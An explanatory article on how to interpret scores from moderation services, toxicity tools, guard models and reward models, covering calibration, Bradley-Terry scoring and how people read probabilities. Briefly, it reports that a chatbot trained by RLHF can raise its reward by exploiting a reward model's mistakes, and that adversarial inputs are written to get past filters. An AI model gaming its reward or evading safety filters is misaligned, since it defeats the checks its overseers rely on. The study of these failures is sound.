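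The verbal labels can mislead too. In the sample response, sexually explicit content has a probability score of 0.23 and the label "negligible". If 0.23 were a calibrated probability, nearly one in four responses with that score would be sexually explicit, and few people would call that negligible. A developer who multiplies the probability and severity scores to get an expected harm is also assuming that a severity of 0.8 is twice as bad as 0.4, but Google Cloud doesn't define the scale that way.

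### Toxic to whom?

Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments. Its homepage, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. If the scores are calibrated, a comment with a score of 0.8 would seem toxic to about eight in ten readers, but the score doesn't measure how toxic the comment is.

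The right score depends on who the readers are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports how people rated a large set of comments. Participants labelled 53% of them "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% very or extremely toxic, but they disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. A score calibrated for one group of raters can be wrong for the users of another website.

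"Someone" is also ambiguous. Suppose 10% of readers would find a comment toxic. If "someone" means one randomly chosen reader, the right score is 0.10. If it means at least one of 20 readers who react independently, the right score is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. A website that wants to know whether a comment will drive anyone away needs something closer to the second probability.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. Researchers had used Perspective as a standard measure of toxicity, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats its closure as a lesson about relying on such measuring tools. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun a study that used Perspective's scores. Websites that set a threshold such as 0.7 will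 have to choose a new one for whatever tool they use instead.

### What OpenAI has called its scores

OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text and images in 13 categories, such as violence and harassment. Its earlier documentation described the numbers as raw scores that "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a user who quotes it in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*.

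OpenAI changed its description of the scores in September 2024, when it released a new model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced that the scores now represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately and would be much more consistent across future models. A companion post for developers, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, added that thresholds set on one model should work very similarly on later ones. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability of a violation in every version, a developer can upgrade without choosing new thresholds.

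Moving from the old model to the new one was less simple. A user who replied to the post had run the same input through both. The old model gave harassment and graphic violence scores of about 0.46 each. The new one gave harassment 0.89 and graphic violence 0.18.

The sample output in the post shows a score of 0.63 for threatening harassment but only 0.30 for harassment. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so it can't be more probable than harassment. Each score could still be calibrated for its own category, but they can't both be the right probability for this message given the same information. The model may treat the categories as separate, so that "harassment" means something closer to harassment without threats. A developer who looked only at the harassment score could miss a threat.

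OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) reports the same model's performance as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, against recall, the share of violations that the filter catches, at each threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate. OpenAI's figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The gap may partly reflect different base rates in the test data.

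AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, and the document gives no calibration error, so it can't confirm the 2024 announcement.

OpenAI is more cautious in its current guide, which describes a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. It warns that developers' own rules based on the scores may need recalibrating, because it plans to keep upgrading the model. It also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

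"Contains violence" is also a different event from "violates a policy". In one of the guide's examples, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8, which is reasonable because the frame depicts violence. But a website about films might allow the image, and would be wrong to read the score as an 80% chance that it breaks the site's rules. A filter can also flag a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses harmful content.

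### A photo flagged at 0.35

In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked about an image that the moderation service had flagged for violence with a score of only 0.35. The developer wanted to publish harmless pictures that might include a skull or a weapon, and wondered whether to allow flagged images with scores below 50%.

If the scores are calibrated, it makes sense to flag an image at 0.35 when a missed violation does at least about 1.9 times (0.65 / 0.35) as much harm as a wrong flag. Another user replied that OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds and that they aren't 0.5. The developer could label a sample of their own images to find out how often those scoring around 0.35 are violations.

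The developer also asked whether a score of 50% or more for sexual content meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The score expresses the model's confidence that the category applies, so either picture could receive a high score. The developer was reading it as a measure of explicitness.

A third, more dangerous idea in the post was "zero tolerance" for some categories, including sexual content involving minors, for which the photo scored exactly 0. OpenAI's service doesn't assess images for that category, and returns 0 whenever it receives an image without text. The zero means "not assessed", so a rule based on it would never block an image. The service's output also lists the types of input that each score covers, so software can tell a real score of zero from a category that wasn't assessed. OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate classifier for detecting sexual content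 involving minors in images.

### Why the highest score is not the chance of any violation

Many developers want one score instead of 13. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes software that wraps OpenAI's service and reports the highest category score as the overall score. The software rejects content if OpenAI flagged it or if the highest score exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default).

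If the scores are probabilities, the highest one is the chance of the most likely violation. The chance of at least one violation can be much greater. For categories with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

Suppose a message has a calibrated score of 0.3 for each of harassment, illicit advice and self-harm. If the three violations always occur together, the chance of any violation is 30%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If they never occur together, it is 90%. The wrapper would report 0.3 and accept the message in all three cases, even though the message probably breaks a rule in the last two.

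The scores alone can't show which case applies, because they contain no information about how the categories overlap. Adding the scores for the developer's photo gives 0.54, but this counts graphic violence twice, since it is also violence. If each subcategory is treated as part of its parent, the chance of any violation is between 0.350 and 0.365. The highest score is a good approximation here because one category dominates. A company that regularly needs the chance of any violation should label a sample of messages by whether they contain one and calibrate a score against those labels.

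The wrapper would report a score of 0.35 for this photo and reject it even though the score is below the 0.5 threshold, because OpenAI's own flag is enough for a rejection. A moderator who saw only the two numbers might reasonably suspect a bug.

False alarms add up in a similar way. Suppose each of 13 category filters wrongly flags 1% of safe messages. If their errors are independent, a system that blocks a message whenever any of them flags it will block 1 − 0.99^13, or 12%, of safe messages.

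### How a guard model computes its score

With a guard model that anyone can download, a developer can see where the score comes from. The guard reads a policy and a conversation and then gives a verdict, typically "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes the verdict, it assigns a logit to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Software takes the logits for the two verdicts and applies the softmax function to them:

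P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

If the logits are 7.44 for "unsafe" and 5 for "safe", the difference is 2.44 and the score is 0.92. This is the probability that the model would write "unsafe" if it had to choose between the two words. The formula ignores everything else the model might have written, so if the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 46%, "safe" 4% and other words 50%, the score would still be 0.92. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice the two verdicts usually account for nearly all the probability when the guard may only choose between them.

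Training on labelled examples brings the chance that a guard model outputs the word "unsafe" closer to the chance that the content is unsafe, but the two can still differ. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guard models on inputs with almost no content. The first version of Meta's Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe. When the prompt was the single word "unsafe", the probability fell to 18.2%, although the word alone is not a harmful request.

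A guard's score can also reflect the safety of the user's request rather than that of the chatbot's response. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard on blank responses, which are harmless whatever the user wrote. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after safe requests, but only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones.

*Safety Reconstructed* found the same problem in newer guards. The researchers paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard judged the responses unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the request was unsafe, and WildGuard did so 31 points more often. The increase was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, and below half a point for two guards that use separate instructions for judging requests and responses. So a score labelled "unsafe response" may partly reflect the chance that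 the request was unsafe.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that safety filters' scores shift when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning, especially in smaller models. Training the filters to score paraphrases more consistently also improved their calibration.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks in 2024 and found all of them miscalibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for judging prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging responses, at 11.4%. Several guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another.

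No method tested for correcting the scores afterwards worked reliably for every guard and benchmark. Temperature scaling, fitted on one benchmark and applied to the others, only reduced WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%, and it raised MD-Judge's on responses from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration measures which verdict a guard favours on a blank input and adjusts its other scores to compensate. It helped most guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%.

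*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared 13 guards, including several newer ones. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%. The table shows the ECE of five guards on five of the seven benchmarks, with their average over all seven:

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails | XSTest responses | Harmless prompts | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 4.0% | 16.0% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
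| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.7% | 7.1% | 26.6% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 8.0% | 20.6% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.5% | 8.8% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 23.5% | 13.8% |

Each guard's ECE varies much more between benchmarks than the averages vary between guards. Llama Guard 3's ECE is less than half of LLaDA-Guard's on the OpenAI Moderation set but nearly twice as high on BeaverTails. A company would learn more from testing a guard on a few hundred of its own labelled messages than from the averages.

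The studies aren't directly comparable, so the fall from 14.4% to 8.75% may not reflect two years of progress. Their results differ even for the same guard on the same benchmark. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat was 19.8% in the 2024 study and 8.0% in the 2026 one, and on the OpenAI Moderation set it was 33.8% and 20.6%. Differences in the bins, the instructions or how the researchers ran the guards might explain this.

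ECE can also hide confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%. But log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was 1.69 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.50 for NemoGuard. Llama Guard 4 probably made more mistakes with near-certain scores.

LLaDA-Guard doesn't use the probability of a verdict word. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The difference serves as the logit:

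s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

If the model's estimates are accurate and safe and unsafe texts are equally common, Bayes' theorem implies that σ(s) is the probability that the text is unsafe. If only 1% of messages are unsafe, a score of 0.92 corresponds to a probability of about 10% after correcting for the base rate. The model chooses the hidden words at random, so the same text can get slightly different scores on different runs. Averaging over several runs improved the calibration.

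A guard called ResponseGuard had an even lower ECE of 4.3%, on a different set of benchmarks, and temperature scaling reduced this to 1.5%. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, designed it to screen chatbots' answers to text and images. The guard compares a numerical summary of the conversation with learned examples of safe and harmful content, and produces a score in a single step.

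ResponseGuard was still wrong about 17.2% of cases, but because it was well calibrated, its confidence scores helped identify the doubtful ones. When Na set aside the half of cases with the lowest confidence, which could be sent to a human reviewer, the error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%. Average confidence was lower on images (0.835) than on text (0.895), and the guard also made more mistakes on images.

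Na also ran the guard on answers as a chatbot wrote them. The guard rechecked the answer after every sentence and stopped it as soon as the score reached 0.5. This interrupted 95% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Part of the reason is probably that, as with the category scores, only the highest score matters, so a harmless answer with ten sentences gives the guard ten chances to raise a false alarm.

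Calibration also generally worsens on adversarial inputs, which people write to get past a filter, so it is probably worse than results on ordinary benchmarks suggest wherever such attacks are common.

### Guards that reason first

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This gives the developer an explanation and often improves accuracy, but it makes the scores much less informative. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, were 0 or 1.

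When a guard model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the score depends on that reasoning as well as the message. Once the guard has written several sentences arguing that a message is dangerous, "unsafe" is almost certain to come next, so the score is close to 1 even if the argument is wrong. The score measures how well the verdict follows from the argument, while the moderator wants to know how likely the message is to be harmful.

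Chegini and colleagues observed this by interrupting a model after each word of its reasoning and reading off the score it would have given at that point. For one safe message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average across wrongly flagged messages also rose steadily. Some rise is expected in that group because it contains only messages that ended above 50%, but this doesn't explain why the scores came so close to 100%.

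Na's results suggest that letting the guard reason many times and counting how often it concludes "unsafe" would do little to recover a graded score. When the guard reasoned again about the same text, its verdict changed only 2.5% of the time (7.8% for images), and it usually repeated its mistakes.

A guard whose scores are all 0 or 1 is calibrated only if it never makes mistakes. Its confidence in every verdict is 100%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate. Temperature scaling can lower its overall confidence but can't separate cases with identical scores.

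The problem shows up in practice when a company needs a low false-positive rate, the share of safe messages that the filter wrongly flags. Chegini and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety filter and tested it on nine datasets. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the filter caught 76.9% of unsafe cases on average but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until the filter flagged at most 1% of safe cases, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same false-positive rate.

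Suppose a company applies these average rates to 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe:

| Guard and setting | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, threshold of 0.5 | 77 | 1,515 | 5% |
| With reasoning, 1% false-positive rate | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| Without reasoning, 1% false-positive rate | 40 | 99 | 29% |

Raising the threshold removes most false alarms, but when the filter uses reasoning, this also removes most correct alarms, because both have scores near 1. Chegini and colleagues also plotted the scores as log-odds, which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and many safe messages still had very high scores, so rounding alone doesn't explain the overlap. Na found a similar loss in GuardReasoner-VL, which kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

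Reasoning can also improve detection. Chegini and colleagues tested models on detecting hallucinations, defined here as answers that a given source text doesn't support. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of them with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It made few false alarms on this dataset to begin with, so the threshold didn't have to rise much to reach that rate. Averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning caught 79.2%. Across the hallucination datasets, this average generally matched or beat the better of the two methods, but it requires running the model twice.

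Instructions can help too. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on one safety dataset from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false-positive rate. Guards that answered directly still did better overall.

### Scores written out as text

A developer who can't see a model's logits may ask it for a number, for example "give your verdict and your confidence from 0 to 100". The reply looks like any other score, but the model writes it as text, just as it would write a date or a price. The number also usually expresses confidence in the chosen verdict, so the developer has to convert "safe, 95" to 0.05 before comparing it with a score for "unsafe".

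Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score, using the same instructions for QwQ-32B. The table shows the average share of unsafe cases that it caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Type of score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from logits | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written as text | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the written scores caught no unsafe cases on five of the nine datasets. On one of those five, the scores from logits caught 94.9% of them. Yet the two types of score ranked cases similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8.

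This is probably because the model writes only a few different numbers. Suppose it scores 1,000 safe messages and 1,000 unsafe ones, and its highest "unsafe" score is 95, which it gives to 30 of the safe messages and 600 of the unsafe ones. A threshold of 95 catches 60% of the unsafe messages but has a false-positive rate of 3%. A threshold of 96 catches none. No setting in between gives a false-positive rate of 1%, because the 30 safe messages all have the same score as the 600 unsafe ones.

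## What does a reward model's score measure?

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single number, which developers use to rank responses or to train other models. The number can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. The difference between two scores for the same prompt implies how likely people are to prefer one response to the other, but a single score has no definite meaning by itself.

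Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and a reward model gives one of its replies a score of 2.1. Because of how developers train reward models, a manager can't conclude from this score that the reply is good, or that it is an improvement on last month's average of 1.8.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators read a prompt and two responses and choose the one they prefer. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength θ and assumes that

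P(A preferred to B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B)

so a response three times as strong as another wins three comparisons out of four. The reward r is the logarithm of the strength, which means that θ = e^r. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is the sigmoid function again, applied to the difference between two rewards instead of a classifier's logit. If two replies score 2.1 and 0.9, the difference is 1.2, and the chance that an annotator prefers the first is σ(1.2), or 77%.

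Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Call the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. If the n choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Maximising that product is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm, which is the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

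The pair adds −log 0.77, or 0.26, to the sum if the annotator chose the reply with a score of 2.1, and 1.46 if the annotator chose the other reply. Training therefore widens the score gap between two kinds of response when annotators nearly always prefer the same kind, and keeps it narrow when they often disagree.

### Why a single score has no zero

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds an amount c(x) to every score, where c can be different for each prompt. Then

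(r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

and the loss is exactly the same. Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 also imply a 77% chance that people prefer the first reply. No number of comparisons can show which pair of scores is right, because both predict the same choices.

Since the added amount can depend on the prompt, the comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate to each other. In the table below, the last column adds 5 to the scores for the maths question only:

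| Prompt | Response | Score | Equally valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a polite email | First draft | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Write a polite email | Second draft | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Solve an equation | Right answer | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Solve an equation | Wrong answer | −1.5 | 3.5 |

The right answer to the equation ranks below both emails in the first set of scores, but even the wrong answer ranks above them in the second. A trained network has a specific offset for each prompt, and similar prompts may get similar offsets, but the annotators' choices don't determine those offsets.

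Multiplying the scores changes the loss. Doubling scores of 2.1 and 0.9 doubles their difference to 2.4 and raises the implied preference to 92%. Within one prompt, scores therefore form an interval scale, like calendar years. Each extra point multiplies a response's odds of being preferred by e, or about 2.7.

Some developers set the zero point by convention. One of the methods in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward models' uncertainty, adds a penalty proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))². Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 give a squared sum of 41,209, scores of 2.1 and 0.9 give 9, and scores of 0.6 and −0.6 give 0. The difference is 1.2 in all three pairs, but the penalty is lowest for the last. Zero then means roughly "average for the responses that annotators compared on this prompt". If both responses in the last pair were terrible, the less terrible one would still score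 0.6.

### Whose preference is it?

The 77% is an estimate of how often the people behind the training data would choose the first reply over the second. Sometimes nobody directly compared the pairs in that data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used pairs of Reddit stories and treated the one with more votes as preferred. As with toxicity scores, the company's own customers may judge differently.

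When two replies are both false, people may still prefer the one that is longer or better formatted, so a preference is also not a judgement that the reply is correct. The hard version of RM-Bench, a set of test pairs, checks whether reward models choose the factually right response despite misleading cues such as style and length. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B chose the better response in 94.3% of pairs on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. On the hard version of RM-Bench it was right less than half the time (42.1%), so a higher score on those pairs was evidence that the response was wrong.

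The 77% is also not the probability that the reply is safe. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on how users reacted to chatbots in real conversations, and users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers corrected about 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples. In test pairs where refusing was right, the smaller version of WildReward scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. But the correction also reduced the share of harmless requests for which the model scored a helpful answer above a refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

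### A fixed cut-off for "good enough"

Suppose the company sends every reply that scores above 2 and passes the rest to its staff. With the first set of scores in the table, it would send one email and neither answer to the equation. With the second set, it would send both answers, including the wrong one. The annotators' choices fit both sets equally well, so they can't justify a cut-off of 2.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses avoids the cut-off, but that response may still be bad. If a customer asks about a policy that the chatbot knows nothing about, it may invent 16 answers, and one will still have the highest score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) describes this as picking the least bad of many poor options.

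### An average score reported as quality

The manager's comparison with last month fails for the same reason. If the average rises from 1.8 to 2.1, customers may simply have asked more questions of a kind that gets high scores.

Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts with the same reward model is sounder, because the offset for each prompt cancels. But the average difference can't be turned into a win rate. Suppose a new chatbot scores 4 points higher than the old one on one prompt in five, and 0.5 points lower on the other four. Its average is 0.4 points higher, which would imply a 60% win rate if the difference were the same on every prompt. But its chance of winning is 98% on the one prompt and 38% on each of the other four, which averages 50%. The company should convert each difference to a probability before averaging.

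### A rising score during training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot learns to write the kinds of responses that a reward model scores highly. This training is designed to raise the score, so a rise is weak evidence that the responses are better. The chatbot can also raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Raychev and colleagues studied this by training language models to write stories, using other models as judges. The judges compared two stories at a time and picked the better one instead of giving scores. A larger reference judge, which was not used in this training, also compared the stories. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley-Terry model on the scale used in chess. In one run, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, that 302-point gap means the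 peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one.

A more accurate judge did not always train a better writer. One judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of test pairs and a later version agreed on 82.3%, but training with the earlier version produced the stronger writer. Agreement on a fixed set of human stories doesn't show how well a judge will do on the stories a model learns to write for it.

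Even the reference rating is an imperfect measure of quality. The reference judge matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and no human rated the new stories. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak rating began with the same line. A reader of any one story might not mind that line, and a rating based on single pairs of stories can easily miss the repetition.

### Scores from different reward models

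One reward model may give two replies 2.1 and 0.9 while another gives them 14.0 and 12.8. The gap is 1.2 in both cases, so both imply the same 77% chance that the first reply is preferred, and the second model's higher scores don't mean it rates the replies more highly. Reward models can also differ in scale. WildReward's scores run from 1 to 4, and another model described below uses 1 to 9.

Elo ratings also depend on which competitors take part, even when the judge stays the same. Raychev and colleagues paired a writer and a judge, each with four billion parameters, and the judge gave its verdicts without written reasoning. The writer's peak rating was 961 in one set of comparisons and 1,488 in another, with the same reference judge.

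A developer can compare two reward models on the same labelled pairs by testing how often each gives the better response a higher score. If the developer also wants to use the sizes of the score differences, those need a separate test.

### Are score differences calibrated?

A score difference of 1.2 is calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring response in 77% of the pairs with that difference. *RewardUQ* measures calibration with expected calibration error (ECE) and counts every pair in both orders, since a 77% chance that people prefer A is also a 23% chance that they prefer B.

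*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model has to pick the best of four responses. For four responses, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes a softmax of their scores. If the scores are 2.1, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, the first response has a 64% chance of being the best of the four and a 77% chance of beating the second alone. The study left out the "Ties" category, which didn't fit this format.

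Models with lower ECE also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting responses that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable requirements. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the latter two because a small slip can make a response completely wrong.

Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on the normal version of RM-Bench. They fitted a Platt scaling curve, confidence = σ(a × difference + b), to half the data and measured calibration on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. That result is good, but it depends on a correction fitted to the same benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the raw differences are calibrated.

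Accuracy was higher in this test when the scores differed more. When the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy rose from 77% or 78% to 87%. Accuracy on the other half must therefore have been just under 70%. The Bradley-Terry formula, which would give only 55% for a difference of 0.2, doesn't apply here because Peng and colleagues trained WildReward with a different loss.

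Both studies also measured something slightly different from preference. Their benchmarks label one response as better, often because it is correct, and don't record how many people would choose it. A reward model could predict its annotators' choices perfectly and still look miscalibrated on these benchmarks.

Calibration also doesn't show how much the model's estimate would change with different training data. *RewardUQ* covers methods that attach a range to each score, for example by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. If the scores are 2.1 ± 0.5 and 0.9 ± 0.5, the difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, so the chance that people prefer the first reply lies between 55% and 90%.

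The arbitrary zero can distort these ranges. Suppose one model scores the replies 2.1 and 0.9, and a second scores them 4.1 and 2.9. The models agree completely about the preference, but each reply's scores have a standard deviation of 1.4. Using that as the margin of error for each score gives a range from 16% to 98%. The penalty that pulls scores towards zero helps to prevent this, and a developer can avoid it altogether by calculating the range from the difference between the two replies' scores in each model.

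### Adding a calibration layer

The simplest way to give a single score a meaning is to fit a curve from score to probability, using responses that people have labelled good or bad. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, recommends Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and needs more data. If the fitted curve were p = σ(r − 2), where r is the score, a score of 2.1 would mean a 52% chance that the response is good.

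This doesn't change the reward model or its rankings, but the labels cost more than comparisons because people have to judge each response on its own. The right curve can also differ between prompts. If maths responses get an extra 5 points, a single curve fitted to both emails and maths will be wrong for at least one of them, so the company would need a separate curve for each type of question. Roitman adds that the curve goes out of date during reinforcement learning, as the chatbot's responses change.

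### Letting annotators reject both responses

Rho and Lee give the score a real zero by adding a third choice, "neither". They fix the score for "neither" at 0, so the chance that an annotator chooses response A becomes

P(A) = e^(r_A) / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If an annotator can also reject both replies, scores of 2.1 and 0.9 mean that the annotator chooses the first 70% of the time, the second 21% and neither 9%. Adding 100 to both scores would make a rejection almost impossible, so the annotators' choices determine the zero point of the scale. A single score also has a meaning, because an annotator who can only accept or reject a reply with a score of 1.2 will accept it with probability σ(1.2), or 77%.

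The zero represents what annotators will accept on that prompt, and they may be stricter about a factual question than about a poem. Responses with equal scores are therefore equally likely to be accepted, but they may not be equally good. The developer also has to keep the rejected pairs in their natural proportion, because removing some to balance the data shifts the zero and makes responses look more acceptable than they are. Rho and Lee note that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its developers left those cases out.

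Even a meaningful zero is not a safe cut-off when a system picks the best of many responses. Rho and Lee had a small language model continue film reviews from 1,000 openings, and used a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. When the system wrote one continuation per opening, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable ones. When it wrote 32 and kept the highest-scoring one, the number rose to 210, even though average quality improved. The highest of 32 scores is more likely to be an overestimate, especially if few of the continuations are good.

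Raising the cut-off as the number of attempts grew, to 0.60 after 16 and 0.75 after 32, reduced the wrong acceptances to 63. Positive predictive value (PPV) rose from 88.0% to 94.3%, and average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the system sometimes has no acceptable response and must pass the case to a person. The experiment was small and used simulated annotators, so the figures may not carry over to human judgements of a chatbot's replies.

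### Predicting a rating

WildReward predicts a rating instead of a comparison. A language model sorted users' reactions into four levels: 1 for rejecting the response, 2 for correcting an error, 3 for engaging with it (for example, by asking a related question) and 4 for expressing satisfaction. For each response, the reward model estimates the chance that the reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these chances, which equals the expected level. If the chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

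This sets a single scale for all prompts. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on 948 responses to different prompts, and it separated the well-received ones from the badly received ones significantly better than conventional reward models did. However, the comparison favours WildReward because the test labels came from the same source and nearly the same procedure as its training data. On benchmarks that compare pairs of responses, its larger version did better than the conventional models on the hard version of RM-Bench (69.7% against 62.8% for the best of them) but worse than most of them on RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1% for the best).

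An average also hides the spread. A score of 2.5 could mean that users will react at level 2 or 3, or that half will reject the response and half will love it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Suppose A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, while B is equally likely to get a 7 or a 4. A wins whenever it gets an 8, and half the time when it gets a 6, so its chance of winning is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

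Training on comparisons alone still doesn't fix what a 7 means, because any relabelling that keeps the ratings in order leaves these chances unchanged. The researchers therefore also labelled responses as bad, normal or good, and trained the model to place them at 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. They then checked the model's confidence in these three levels on RewardBench, against labels verified by GPT-4o and by people:

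| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The last ECE is for judgments of single responses' quality, so it can't be compared with WildReward's 2.76%, which is for pairs. The quality labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's ranking accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of objectively correct answers, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench's pairs. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, most of which came from an AI with only simple corrections by people. A company that needs both good rankings and interpretable scores may have to pay for more careful labels.

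## How do people understand a probability they are shown?

Moderators can misread a filter's score even when the company has calibrated the filter and decided exactly which event the score refers to. Most of the evidence on how people read probabilities comes from public weather forecasts, which in the United States have included a chance of rain since 1965. Forecasters check the calibration of these numbers, which gives researchers a standard for judging whether people interpret them correctly.

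### A 30% chance of what?

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens about what "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. It offered three answers: it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. The first is correct, because the forecast means that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

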